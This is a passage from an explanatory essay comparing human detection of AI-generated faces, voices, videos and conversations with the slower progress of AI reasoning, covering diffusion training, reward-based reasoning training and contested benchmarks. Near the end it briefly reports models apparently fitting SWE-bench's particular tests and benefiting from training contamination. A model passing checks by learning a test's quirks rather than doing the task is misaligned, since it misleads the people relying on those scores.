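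Lavan and colleagues probably helped the clones by removing breaths, clicks, hesitations and background noise from all the recordings, so that neither the cloned nor the real voices had obvious faults. This is fair in one sense, since a fraudster would also clean up a recording. But breaths and hesitations help a voice sound human, so removing them may have made the real speakers sound more artificial.

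*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports a less extreme result. Listeners thought a clone and a recording of the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time, so the likeness was very good. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated about 60% of the time, but interpreting that figure requires knowing how often they doubted real voices. According to Lavan's paper, they called only 67% of the human voices human. That is still clearly more than the roughly 40% of AI voices they must have called human, and the difference gives a *d*′ of roughly 0.7.

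Ivory and colleagues played the voice clones made by Lavan's group to 172 participants, who detected them at a rate above chance. A practice session may have helped, and a larger group can also reveal a small ability that would not show up among 50 listeners. Participants' accuracy with faces did not predict their accuracy with voices. Participants who felt sure about a face were more likely to be right about it, but their confidence about voices was unrelated to their accuracy.

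### Silent clips and clips with sound

A video generator must keep everything consistent between frames, so it has many more chances to make a visible mistake than an image generator. Even so, people struggle to tell short synthetic clips from real ones. In November 2025, 973 American adults each watched 18 silent clips, half of them synthetic, for the study *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026). The clips showed everyday scenes concerning health, the environment and entertainment, and the synthetic ones came from OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney. On average, participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly.

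Participants had almost no preference for either answer, so bias hardly affected this score. Their average sensitivity (*d*′) was 0.66, which means they could see some difference. Individual scores ranged from 22% to 100%. Before starting, participants expected to get 62% right on average, which was a fair estimate of the difficulty. They were less realistic about how they compared with others, and typically ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high.

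An average of this kind can hide large differences between generators. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 synthetic ones, also silent and lasting 8 to 12 seconds. They used three techniques:

- Text-to-video, which makes a clip from a written description. Viewers correctly labelled 43% of these clips.
- Outpainting, which extends real footage beyond the edges of the frame. Viewers correctly labelled 49%.
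- Image-to-video, which sets a still picture in motion. Viewers correctly labelled 79%.

They also correctly labelled 64% of the real footage. They called 57% of the text-to-video clips real, slightly below that 64%, so the 43% detection rate, though under 50%, doesn't mean those clips looked more real than genuine footage. Viewers could barely tell the text-to-video clips from real ones (*d*′ of about 0.2, calculated from these averages), but they noticed the image-to-video clips easily (*d*′ of about 1.2).

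Viewers answered "AI" for 57% of all the synthetic clips and 36% of the real ones. There were equal numbers of each kind, so about 47% of all answers were "AI", which is a very slight bias towards answering "real". These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that viewers were biased towards suspecting AI.

The comparison between techniques is also weaker than it looks, because Sarfraz and colleagues used a different model for each one. Veo 3 made the text-to-video clips and an open model from Lightricks made the image-to-video ones, so the quality of the model may matter more than the technique. There were only six clips of each kind, so one unusually good or bad clip could move the result by several points. Subject matter also had a large effect, and people accepted only 48% of the real clips of natural scenery as real.

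People did much better in a test with sound. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used ASMR videos, in which someone taps, brushes or cuts things close to a microphone to give the viewer a pleasant tingling feeling. Ten people judged real and synthetic videos, with sound where there was any, and were right 87.5% of the time on average. They scored 81% against the best generator in that comparison, a version of Veo 3.1.

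Close-ups of a knife going through soap leave a generator little room for error, and any sound has to match each movement. But the paper used only ten judges, and their reported F1 score, another measure of accuracy, is too low to fit 87.5% correct on an even mix of real and synthetic clips. The result is little more than a reason to test video with sound properly.

### Holding a conversation

Photographs and short clips don't have to respond to anyone, but a machine in a conversation does. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test that a machine passes if people who exchange typed messages with it can't tell it from a person. Typing makes the test easier because it hides the voice and face. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published a paper titled "Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test."

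Spoken conversation is a harder test. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, tested nine systems that listen to speech and answer aloud, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They recorded 28 volunteers in a studio talking to these systems for 20 to 60 seconds at a time. They put these recordings and others of two people talking into an online game, which asked players whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. By mid-September 2025 they had 2,968 judgements from 397 players.

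Players judged the systems human in 7% to 31% of trials, depending on the system, and judged real people human in 87% of trials in English and 70% in Chinese. Li and colleagues count a system as passing if players call it human more than half the time. That threshold is generous given how often players recognized real people, but all nine systems fell well short of it.

The test was easier for the machines than a real phone call would have been:

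- Players only overheard the conversation, so they couldn't ask awkward questions.
- The researchers evened out the pauses between speakers, which hid any delay before a system replied.
- They discarded recordings in which a system admitted to being an AI.
- They told some systems to play a human role, such as the caller's mother or a friend back from holiday.
- They left out many human conversations with interruptions, because most of the systems could not interrupt naturally.

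To find out what revealed that a speaker was a machine, the researchers had people rate each recording on 18 features. The systems scored close to humans on logical coherence, remembering what the other speaker had said, and pronunciation. They did much worse on rhythm and intonation, and their emotional tone was flat. They rarely used the "ums", vague wording and audible breaths of ordinary speech. They also agreed too eagerly. For example, a system might respond with exaggerated enthusiasm to a plan to spend five days travelling around Korea.

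Li's group concludes that understanding is no longer the main obstacle. This is probably right for conversations of up to a minute about everyday topics, but a system has little opportunity to misunderstand anything in that time. A half-hour conversation between old friends might well expose problems that don't show up in these ratings.

The researchers also included dialogues in which speech software read both speakers' lines from a script. Some scripts were lightly edited transcripts of real conversations, so a human had supplied the words. Players still recognised about 64% of these dialogues as synthetic. The dialogues used different software from Lavan's study, so the results aren't directly comparable, but it seems that a voice that is convincing for one sentence about rainbows may not be convincing in a conversation.

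All nine systems are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. Listeners may improve too. Players who knew the most about AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those who knew the least, so the same system could become less convincing as people get used to hearing machines talk.

### Avatars

An avatar adds a moving face to the voice. *Avatar V* (2026) describes the latest system from the company HeyGen, which uses a short video of a person and either a script or a recording to produce a high-definition video of that person speaking the words. It can clone the person's voice from as little as ten seconds of audio. It also tries to copy their mannerisms, such as the rhythm of their speech and their habitual expressions, because an accurate face with someone else's mannerisms doesn't convince people who know the person.

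HeyGen reports that human judges preferred its results to those of leading competitors, including Veo 3.1. But the company was assessing its own product, and a preference for one synthetic video over another doesn't show that people would take either for real. HeyGen also says that making an avatar whose behaviour people would recognise as a particular person's remains an open challenge. Lips, teeth, eye movements and fleeting expressions matter most to viewers but take up very little of the picture. Ordinary training gives every part of the picture equal weight, so it leaves these details underdeveloped.

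A scripted avatar can also benefit from editing, as nearly all the successful fakes in this research did. Lavan's group regenerated any sentence with an audible fault. Sarfraz's designers made several versions of each clip and kept the best, and Xue's group screened its videos for realism before using them. A live avatar on a video call can't be edited this way. It must produce the words, voice and face in well under a second, and the other person can interrupt, change the subject or ask it to turn its head.

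The speech test therefore gives a rough idea of how well a live avatar would have done in 2025. An avatar using any of those nine systems would have had the same flat intonation and excessive enthusiasm, and viewers could also have looked for faults in its face.

### Where realism has been achieved

The fairest way to measure realism is to compare how often people accept synthetic items as real with how often they accept genuine ones in the same test. The closer the two rates, the more realistic the fakes.

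| What people judged | Synthetic items called real or human | Genuine items called real or human | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of strangers | 80% | 62% | Kramer and colleagues |
| Photographs of celebrities | 68% | 70% | Kramer and colleagues |
| Cropped black-and-white faces | 35% | 65% | Sulimani and colleagues |
| Voice clones reading a sentence | 70% | 72% | Lavan and colleagues |
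| Voices with no human original | 39% | 72% | Lavan and colleagues |
| Silent text-to-video clips | 57% | 64% | Sarfraz and colleagues |
| Silent image-to-video clips | 21% | 64% | Sarfraz and colleagues |
| Spoken conversations | 7–31%, depending on the system | 87% in English, 70% in Chinese | Li and colleagues |

AI can now produce portraits, and cloned voices reading a sentence, that most people can't reliably tell from real ones, at least when someone has picked out a good example. The best silent video clips, a few seconds long, are almost as hard to tell from real footage. There is little evidence on video with sound, but it suggests that people still notice the fakes.

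In the recorded conversations, the systems' replies were coherent and relevant, but their voice and manner revealed that they were machines. Live conversation is therefore the clearest exception to the claim that AI is already realistic. It also doesn't fit the idea that machines learned to seem human before they learned to make sense.

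## Why AI learned to copy appearances before it learned to reason

Realistic appearances came before reasoning only in generative models. By 2022 these models could make faces that people took for photographs, while language models of the same year often failed at multi-step arithmetic. Other kinds of programs could reason much earlier. The Logic Theorist, a program from 1956, proved theorems in symbolic logic, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, about two decades before any machine could produce a convincing portrait.

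There are several explanations for this, and more than one may be right. One of them follows from how developers train the generators.

### How a generator learns an appearance

Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel gave diffusion models their standard form in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). Training takes a real picture *x* and mixes it with random noise *ε*:

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *x* + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · *ε*

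The step number *t* sets the amount of noise. At the first step *a*ₜ is close to 1 and the picture is nearly clean. At the last it is close to 0, and almost nothing but noise remains. A network *f* receives the noisy picture and the step number, and has to predict the noise. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce this error:

average of ‖*ε* − *f*(*x*ₜ, *t*)‖²

This error is the squared difference between the true noise and the predicted noise, summed over all pixels and averaged over many pictures, steps and noise samples. Suppose a pixel's brightness is 0.6, *a*ₜ is 0.25 and the noise is −0.4. The mixed pixel is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.87 × (−0.4), or about −0.05. If the network predicts noise of −0.3, that pixel adds 0.01 to the error.

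A network can predict the noise well only if it has learned what pictures usually look like. It learns where heads and shoulders tend to go from images with heavy noise, in which only large shapes remain visible, and it learns skin texture and eyelashes from images with light noise. People don't have to grade its predictions, because the training software can check them against the noise it added to each pixel. To make a new picture, software starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise, removes part of it and repeats the last two steps, often dozens of times. Developers also supply captions during training, which lets users steer the result with words.

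The synthetic faces in Nightingale and Farid's 2022 study came from an older method, the generative adversarial network, which trains two networks against each other. One learns to tell synthetic faces from photographs. The other produces the synthetic faces, and its training goal is to get them classified as photographs.

Voice cloning can work much like a language model, with short units of sound called audio tokens in place of words. *Avatar V* describes how HeyGen's system does this. The system uses a sample of the person's speech to compute a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that captures the voice's timbre, melody, speed and accent. The model then predicts one audio token after another, based on the script and the embedding. A few seconds of speech can be enough because the model has already learned how people talk from other speakers, so the sample only has to provide information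 about how this person's speech differs.

HeyGen then produces the moving picture in three stages:

1. Software picks frames that show the person from several angles and with several expressions, and uses them to make a still image of the person in the new scene.
2. A network turns noise into a low-resolution video. It uses the soundtrack to match the mouth to individual speech sounds, and the original footage to copy the face and the person's habits of movement. (HeyGen trains it by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network predicts the direction from noise to picture.)
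3. Another network adds fine detail. It also uses the original footage, so that sharpening the face doesn't turn it into someone else's.

HeyGen trained the system on more than 100 million clips. Because ordinary training gives too little weight to small areas such as the lips and eyes, the company added separate penalties for errors in identity, movement and lip synchronisation.

All these methods train a model to produce output that resembles real examples, and resemblance is nearly all that a user wants from a portrait or a voice. Language models also begin by learning to produce text that resembles their examples, but a wrong proof can look almost exactly like a right one. Training for resemblance was therefore much better suited to faces and voices than to reasoning.

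### Realism has a finishing line

A fake portrait only has to be good enough that nobody notices its faults, so fixing errors that people can't see doesn't make it more convincing. Music compression has relied on the same principle for decades, since an MP3 file leaves out sounds that most listeners can't hear. But a wrong step in a proof is still wrong even if every reader misses it.

If this explanation is right, generators should still make the kinds of error that people overlook, and they do. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural-looking generated video of a block sliding down a ramp. But when a model generated two blocks of different mass, released together on identical ramps, one reached the bottom first. They should have arrived together, because with equal friction their mass makes no difference. A viewer who sees only one block cannot tell whether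 its speed is wrong, because the video does not show how slippery the ramp is.

The realism needed to fool viewers, however, depends on how closely they look. *Physion-Eval* (2026) reports that experts looking for faults in generated videos of scenes that depend on physics found at least one physical glitch in 83.3% of those with a third-person view and 93.5% of those with a first-person view. The American adults in Xue's study, who judged everyday clips, often mistook generated ones for real.

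The explanation also has trouble with faces. People are unusually sensitive to them, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested in 1970 that almost-human figures would unsettle viewers for this reason. If human perception sets the standard, a convincing face should be harder to generate than a convincing pile of stones, yet faces were among the first things that generators got right. That standard means a generator doesn't have to be perfect, but it doesn't explain how quickly one becomes good enough. A likely reason for the early success with faces is that cropped and centred portraits are very much alike, and the internet holds millions of them.

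### Many acceptable faces, few acceptable answers

An enormous number of different faces would satisfy a request for a portrait of a middle-aged woman, but the only correct answer to 17 times 24 is 408. Small changes to a good portrait usually leave another good portrait, whereas changing one sign in a proof usually ruins it, even though most theorems have many possible proofs. A model that only comes close to its examples will therefore produce plenty of acceptable faces but few acceptable proofs.

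On this view, a task should become harder as the request becomes more specific. Evidence from spoken conversations tested by Li and colleagues fits this. Listeners mistook speech software reading both parts of a script for a human more often than they mistook most of the systems that had to reply live. Replying live is the more specific request because the words have to suit what the other person has just said, whereas a script supplies them in advance. The comparison is imperfect because the scripts and the live systems used different voices.

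Lavan's voice experiment suggests the opposite. Listeners took voice clones for human far more often than voices with no human original, even though a clone has to match one person and the other voices could sound like anyone. This may be because ElevenLabs has a better method for making clones. But the recording a clone has to match also gives the model an example of what to produce. A narrow target seems to be a serious difficulty only when the model has to work out for itself what would meet it.

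*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave video generators a first frame and an instruction, such as driving several cars along tracks of their own colour without crossing a wall. A language model that can interpret images gave each clip one mark for completing the task and another for obeying the rules, and the clip's score was the product of the two. The best generator overall, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, scored 61 out of 100 on arranging and selecting objects and 45 on puzzles with strict rules. Most of the other models also did worse on the puzzles, but MiniMax-H3 scored 51 on them and 42 on arranging and selecting objects.

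### Errors that stay local and errors that multiply

In a generated image of a face, a badly drawn earring doesn't spoil the mouth next to it, but in a chain of reasoning, later steps use the results of earlier ones, so one mistake can make everything after it useless. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, the chance that 100 steps are all right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 99.9% accuracy per step, it is about 90%. An improvement in per-step accuracy that looks small can therefore turn a system that usually fails at long problems into one that usually solves them, which may be part of why reasoning seemed to improve so suddenly.

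This calculation is misleading when a system can find and correct its mistakes. Suppose it still makes an error in 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten. Only 0.1% of steps then stay wrong, and the chance of finishing 100 steps with no uncorrected errors rises from 37% to about 90%. A program that checks proofs can catch nearly all the errors in a proof.

Mistakes also tend to cluster. A model may get most of the steps wrong on a problem it misreads and every step right on one it understands. For the same average accuracy, this produces more flawless chains of reasoning than independent mistakes would. Some errors also don't matter, because a model can make them and still reach the right answer.

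In four openly available video models, He and colleagues found that diffusion rarely corrected a wrong solution to a puzzle, even though each step revises the whole picture. They looked at the unfinished video at several stages and noted which solution it showed. Between any two stages, a wrong solution turned into a right one in less than 1% of cases. Between the 10th and 20th steps, about a quarter of the videos changed from one wrong solution to another. From the 20th step to the 40th, 91% kept the solution they had. The later steps mostly sharpened the picture of the solution the model had reached early on.

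*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) cites a more favourable analysis, in which the early steps of a specially trained model held several possible solutions and gradually eliminated all but one. The two findings are compatible because a model can choose among several solutions at the start and still fail to detect later that the chosen one is wrong. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) also found that small errors early in a long visual task could build up and make the final result fail. A language model that writes out its steps can go back and replace one, which gives it an advantage over a video generator that settles on a solution within the first few steps.

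### What recordings contain and text leaves out

A photograph of a face shows everything a generator needs to reproduce for that view, and a recording of a voice contains the entire sound. Most text, however, records people's conclusions but not how they reached them. A published proof rarely mentions failed approaches, and a doctor's letter may give a diagnosis without the alternatives the doctor rejected. Language models were therefore trained on complete examples of finished writing but few complete examples of the thinking behind it.

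If missing steps are the problem, supplying them should help. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* provides a good test because its million training clips show each puzzle being solved from the first frame to the last. He and colleagues compared models trained on these clips with the versions from which they started:

| Model | Tasks built like the training puzzles | Partly similar tasks | Tasks with no such similarity |
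|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 15.3 → 55.8 | 17.8 → 34.9 | 29.2 → 35.4 |
| Wan2.1 | 11.3 → 25.1 | 17.0 → 20.2 | 25.6 → 22.0 |
| LTX-2.3 | 15.0 → 24.1 | 18.2 → 23.6 | 15.5 → 19.2 |

Training on complete solutions helped all three models, but mainly with the kinds of puzzle they were trained on. Adding more examples eventually stopped helping, and even the best model performed well below people. Developers can also reward a video model for correct solutions, as they already do with language models. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies this method to mazes and to Sokoban, a box-pushing game, where a program can check whether a clip obeys the rules.

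Falling objects are a problem for this explanation, because video generators get their motion wrong even though a video of a falling ball contains its entire path and the training videos must include an enormous number of falls. The videos are shot from different distances and angles and run at different speeds, so the same law of gravity produces a different pattern of pixels in each one. Complete recordings are enough for a generator to copy what something looks like, but apparently not to learn the rule behind its movement.

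### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox seems to contradict this account. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement was difficult or impossible. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these abilities until people could use them without effort. Abstract thought, which Moravec called the "thinnest veneer of human thought", is recent, and it feels difficult because people are not very good at it.

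Moravec was writing about perceiving and acting, which are different from generating an image. A portrait generator can produce any face that looks plausible, but a robot looking at a kitchen table has to work out where a glass actually is. If it grips the glass badly, the glass breaks and the rest of the task fails. Photographs and videos also don't record the force and touch that gripping requires. Perception and action therefore share most of the features that made reasoning hard for generative models, which is why robots' ability to handle objects has lagged far behind image generation.

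Moravec found some kinds of reasoning easy for computers, such as playing checkers. Checkers has a small board and a complete set of rules that a programmer can write down. Nobody could write down the rules for giving legal advice or planning an experiment, so computers couldn't do these tasks until there were methods that learn from examples.

Tests of perception partly support the distinction between making and perceiving. Thozhiyoor and colleagues showed videos to four models that can interpret images, and asked whether the paired objects moved correctly. The best agreed with the right answer about two-thirds of the time, and the other three were right in 50% to 55% of cases, close to guessing. (The paper gives no human score for comparison, and some of the violations might escape people too.)

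Learning to make images also seems to teach a model something about perceiving them. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Google's video generator Veo 3 could trace the outlines in photographs, which it had not been specifically trained to do. Its best result in ten attempts scored 0.77, compared with 0.90 for the best purpose-built system.

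### Does realism imply understanding?

We can safely assume that someone who paints a realistic horse can also recognise a horse and answer simple questions about one. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), Peter West, Ximing Lu and colleagues questioned whether this holds for machines, proposing that models trained to reproduce expert work can become better at producing it than at understanding it. They tested this by having models and people produce answers or images, choose the right one from several, and answer questions about what a model had made. The models often matched or beat people at producing answers or images, but they did worse than people at choosing the right one and made mistakes about their own output.

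That result is dated because it concerned models such as GPT-4 and an early Midjourney. For images, the paper also used one model to draw and others to choose, so it didn't show that a single system could draw what it failed to understand. Physics tests avoid this problem by looking for signs of understanding in the generated video itself.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, used 40 simple experiments, including pendulums, light beams and melting ice. Eight models each generated four videos of every experiment, and software measured whether the motion fitted the relevant law. Thozhiyoor and colleagues measured pairs of objects in eight kinds of experiment. Several of these tests also have a separate score for how a video looks:

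| Test | Appearance or consistency | Physics or reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Thozhiyoor and colleagues: six generators | About 0.8 out of 1 | 0.15 to 0.42 out of 1 |
| Gao and colleagues: free fall, eight generators | Every clip passed | 27 out of 100 on average |
| *ViGoR-Bench*: Kling 1.6 on reasoning tasks | 77% | 1.6% |

The free-fall score of 27 overstates how well the models reproduce physics. A clip earns up to 15 points just for keeping its objects recognisable and continuous, and every clip that passed that check got at least 12. Scored on physics alone, the models get only about 14 to 17 out of 100. An object falling from rest should cover four times the distance in twice the time, but the objects in these clips mostly did not.

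Results varied greatly between experiments. All eight models scored above 93 when water had to settle at the same level in connected vessels, but none earned any points for physics when a block of ice with a stone inside had to melt in water. Seedance 2.5 had the best overall score, 57.76. Animations that Gao's group built to obey the laws averaged 97.5 for physics, so high scores are possible. But the software ranked pairs of generated videos in the same order as a human judge only 52% of the time. Human judges agreed with each other in 57% of cases, so physical correctness is hard to judge by eye.

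Thozhiyoor's scores need some care as well. For most experiments, the score compares two measurements, *A* and *B*, that should be equal:

score = 1 − |*A* − *B*| / (*A* + *B*)

If two blocks should arrive together but one takes two seconds and the other takes three, the score is 0.8. A score of 0.42 would mean one took nearly four times as long as the other. For collisions, the test only checks which of two blocks slides further, so picking at random would be right about half the time, but no model scored above 0.08 on this test. Scores that low suggest many clips failed in some other way, for example because a block never moved or an object disappeared.

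The larger model scored higher overall on physics in both families (0.42 against 0.21 for Wan2.2, and 0.20 against 0.15 for Cosmos-2.5), although the gains were uneven and the larger models did worse in some experiments. These scores seem to contradict the paper's conclusion that making a network larger doesn't improve its physics.

Other low scores come partly from models that don't follow instructions. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited a benchmark that compares generated videos with films of real experiments. The audit corrected 58% of the samples, many of which had unclear instructions or irrelevant movement in the film, and the corrections changed the ranking of the six models tested. The models scored between about 25 and 35, where 100 means that the generated video is as close to the film as a second take of the same experiment.

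OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 41 in a single run in October 2025, but 16 in April 2026 with the same instructions. Better instructions raised the April score to 27, largely by stopping unwanted camera movement. A moving camera ruins the comparison with the film whether or not the model has learned how dominoes fall.

Even with these reservations, some convincing-looking videos in every one of these tests broke simple physical laws. Realism is therefore poor evidence that a generator has learned the laws of physics. It may still have learned something useful about the world, as Wiedemer's group at Google DeepMind argues. The group compares a video's successive frames, which it calls a "chain of frames", to the written steps of a reasoning model. Given up to ten attempts per maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of five-by-five mazes, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2.

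With ten attempts, a model that succeeded only once in seven tries could reach 78%, and someone would still have to pick out the correct clip. Veo also passes each instruction through a language model that rewrites it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably supplied the answers to some tasks, such as Sudoku. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone couldn't reliably solve the mazes from a picture. When the mazes were laid out in text characters, it did better than Veo on small ones but worse on nine-by-nine ones.

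A month later, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, judged video models "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own. The models did reasonably well on short tasks and badly on long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic. Tests of newer models by He and colleagues in 2026 have not settled whether video models can reason reliably. Seedance 2.0 scored 51 overall and Veo 3.1 scored 32. He and colleagues kept a task only if at least one leading model solved a sample of it and at least one failed, which excluded the easiest and hardest tasks. This selection made middling scores likely, so the scores can't show what share of visual problems in general these models can solve.

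He's group ran two further experiments that help show what the models lack. When the instructions spelled out the entire solution, scores rose only a little, so much of the difficulty is in drawing a correct sequence of events rather than finding the answer. When the researchers redrew the same puzzles as line art, the ranking of the models changed, and open models were affected most. A system that had grasped the structure of a maze should do about equally well in either style. Video models seem to have learned many regularities that hold in familiar-looking footage. Some of these are enough to solve a puzzle, but the models don't apply them reliably when the appearance or the task changes.

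### Predictions made in advance

Moravec made his claim decades before generative models, and it still describes robots fairly well. He did not predict that making pictures would be easy for machines. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys did predict that convincing imitation would come before advanced mathematics, but synthetic faces already fooled people by 2023, and the surveys included no question about the reasons for these predictions.

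In talks in 2023, LeCun used the argument about multiplying errors to predict that language models would go wrong more and more as their answers grew longer, and that nobody could fix this without redesigning them. The forecast failed. Reasoning models now write much longer answers than the models of 2023 did, and they are far better at mathematics. LeCun's arithmetic was right, but he underestimated how well a model could learn to correct itself. When OpenAI presented its first Sora model in February 2024 as a step towards simulating the world, he replied that realistic video doesn't show that a system understands physics, and the tests of 2025 and 2026 support this.

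The best-supported explanation is that text leaves out the thinking behind it. In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained language models to write out intermediate steps, expecting this to help with long calculations, and it did. Reasoning models grew out of the same idea.

The finishing line and the number of acceptable answers are mostly explanations after the fact. Engineers had long known about the limits of perception, but from those limits alone they would have expected faces to come late. Successful predictions could still support both explanations. If unnoticed errors really don't count against a generator, live avatars should become convincing while video models still fail to make the two sliding blocks arrive together, unless someone trains them specifically on physics. If ordinary video models learned to do this without such training, the finishing line would explain much less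 than it seems to now.

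## Whether reasoning still lags

Language models learned from text that mostly leaves out the thinking behind it, so developers needed another source of worked reasoning. They had models write out their own reasoning, then trained them on the attempts that led to right answers. OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known model trained this way. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) credits it with showing, in December 2024, that training a model to reason at greater length and using more computing power per question could improve results in mathematics and coding.

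### Training on answers a program can mark

In simplified form, the training works like this:

1. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can mark, such as calculations with known results or code that must pass a set of tests.
2. The model attempts each problem many times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A program marks each final answer, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and ignores the steps before it.
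4. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the words of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely.
5. The cycle starts again with other problems.

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5. Subtracting both from 100 leaves 30, but this removes the ten multiples of 10 twice. Adding them back once gives 40.

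A model might make this correction in two of eight attempts and answer 30 in the other six. The average mark is 0.25. A common version of the method subtracts this average from each mark, giving +0.75 for each good attempt and −0.25 for each bad one, then makes similar attempts more or less likely in proportion to the result. If every round of training doubled the odds of making the correction, the model would make it in 25% of attempts at first, then 40%, 57% and 73%.

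The model can learn without being told where it went wrong, but it must sometimes succeed. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Marking only final answers also rewards an attempt in which two mistakes cancel out.

This training tends to make attempts longer, because a model that checks its work or tries a second approach gets more answers right. Developers can also use more computing power after training by letting the model try a question several times. If each attempt has a 25% chance of being right and the attempts are independent, at least one of eight will be right about 90% of the time. Developers still need a way to pick out the right answer. A program that can test the answers will find it, but taking the most common answer would fail here, because six of the eight attempts gave 30.

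### Rising scores and faulty tests

FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, consists of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026 to deal with errors in 42% of its problems, and the corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. Faulty problems may have held the early score down, but not by much. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% overall would have been only about 9% on the rest.

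Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose just as steeply, from 3% in 2025 to 95% in 2026. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require almost no specialised knowledge, so models can't have improved simply by training on more mathematics.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for models to fix, is a less encouraging case. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% in October 2024, and Claude Opus 5 reached 97% in July 2026. But OpenAI had announced in February 2026 that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. It found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which inflates their scores. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had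 tests that reject correct solutions, which makes scores too low.

That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. A model that always wrote correct code but knew nothing about the tests would probably fail some of them. A score of 97% therefore suggests that the model had learned what these particular tests required, as well as how to repair software.

### The argument over Apple's puzzles

A 2025 dispute concerned whether reasoning models were reasoning at all. In June, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.

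The models did well on small puzzles but got almost nothing right beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle hardly helped. The Apple group took these results as evidence of a basic limit on how these models reason.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767, more than the models could write out within their output limit. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the Apple group had marked the models as failing them. Models could write a short program to print the moves for the tower when Lawsen asked for one.

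A group in Spain then repeated some of the experiments. When it used only river-crossing puzzles that had a solution, models solved very large ones. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, and they can't have run out of space to write the answer with so few discs.

Small slips could account for that, because the chance of at least one error grows with every step. Eight discs take 255 moves, so a model that got each move right 99% of the time would finish without a mistake in only about 8% of attempts. A low, constant error rate can therefore produce a sudden collapse, even if there is no puzzle size at which reasoning stops. This would also explain why knowing the method didn't help, since the models struggled to carry it out.

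The Apple study did show that the models of early 2025 couldn't reliably follow a long procedure without running code. That was a real weakness, though most people would also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves, and a model with programming tools can write a program to do the task instead.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems are a better test than benchmarks, provided nobody has already solved them, because a model cannot have memorised the answers. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than 1,000 problems, and in November 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. But Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* recounts that the model had searched the internet and reproduced existing solutions that had gone unnoticed.

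Ten days later the company Harmonic announced that its model Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124 in six hours, and a proof checker accepted the proof. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects these problems, pointed out that Aristotle had solved the easier of the problem's two versions. The mathematician Terence Tao found that the easier version arose because Erdős had left out a condition in two of three papers. Without that condition, the problem follows from a known theorem.

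Proof checkers matter here because AI can now produce proofs too long for anyone to read. The most widely used is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, uses basic axioms to check a proof's logic for gaps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Lean doesn't work like a language model, so a proof can't pass just by sounding right.

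#### Navier–Stokes

For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations could develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite, in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that such a flow could, with both a written proof and a version in Lean.

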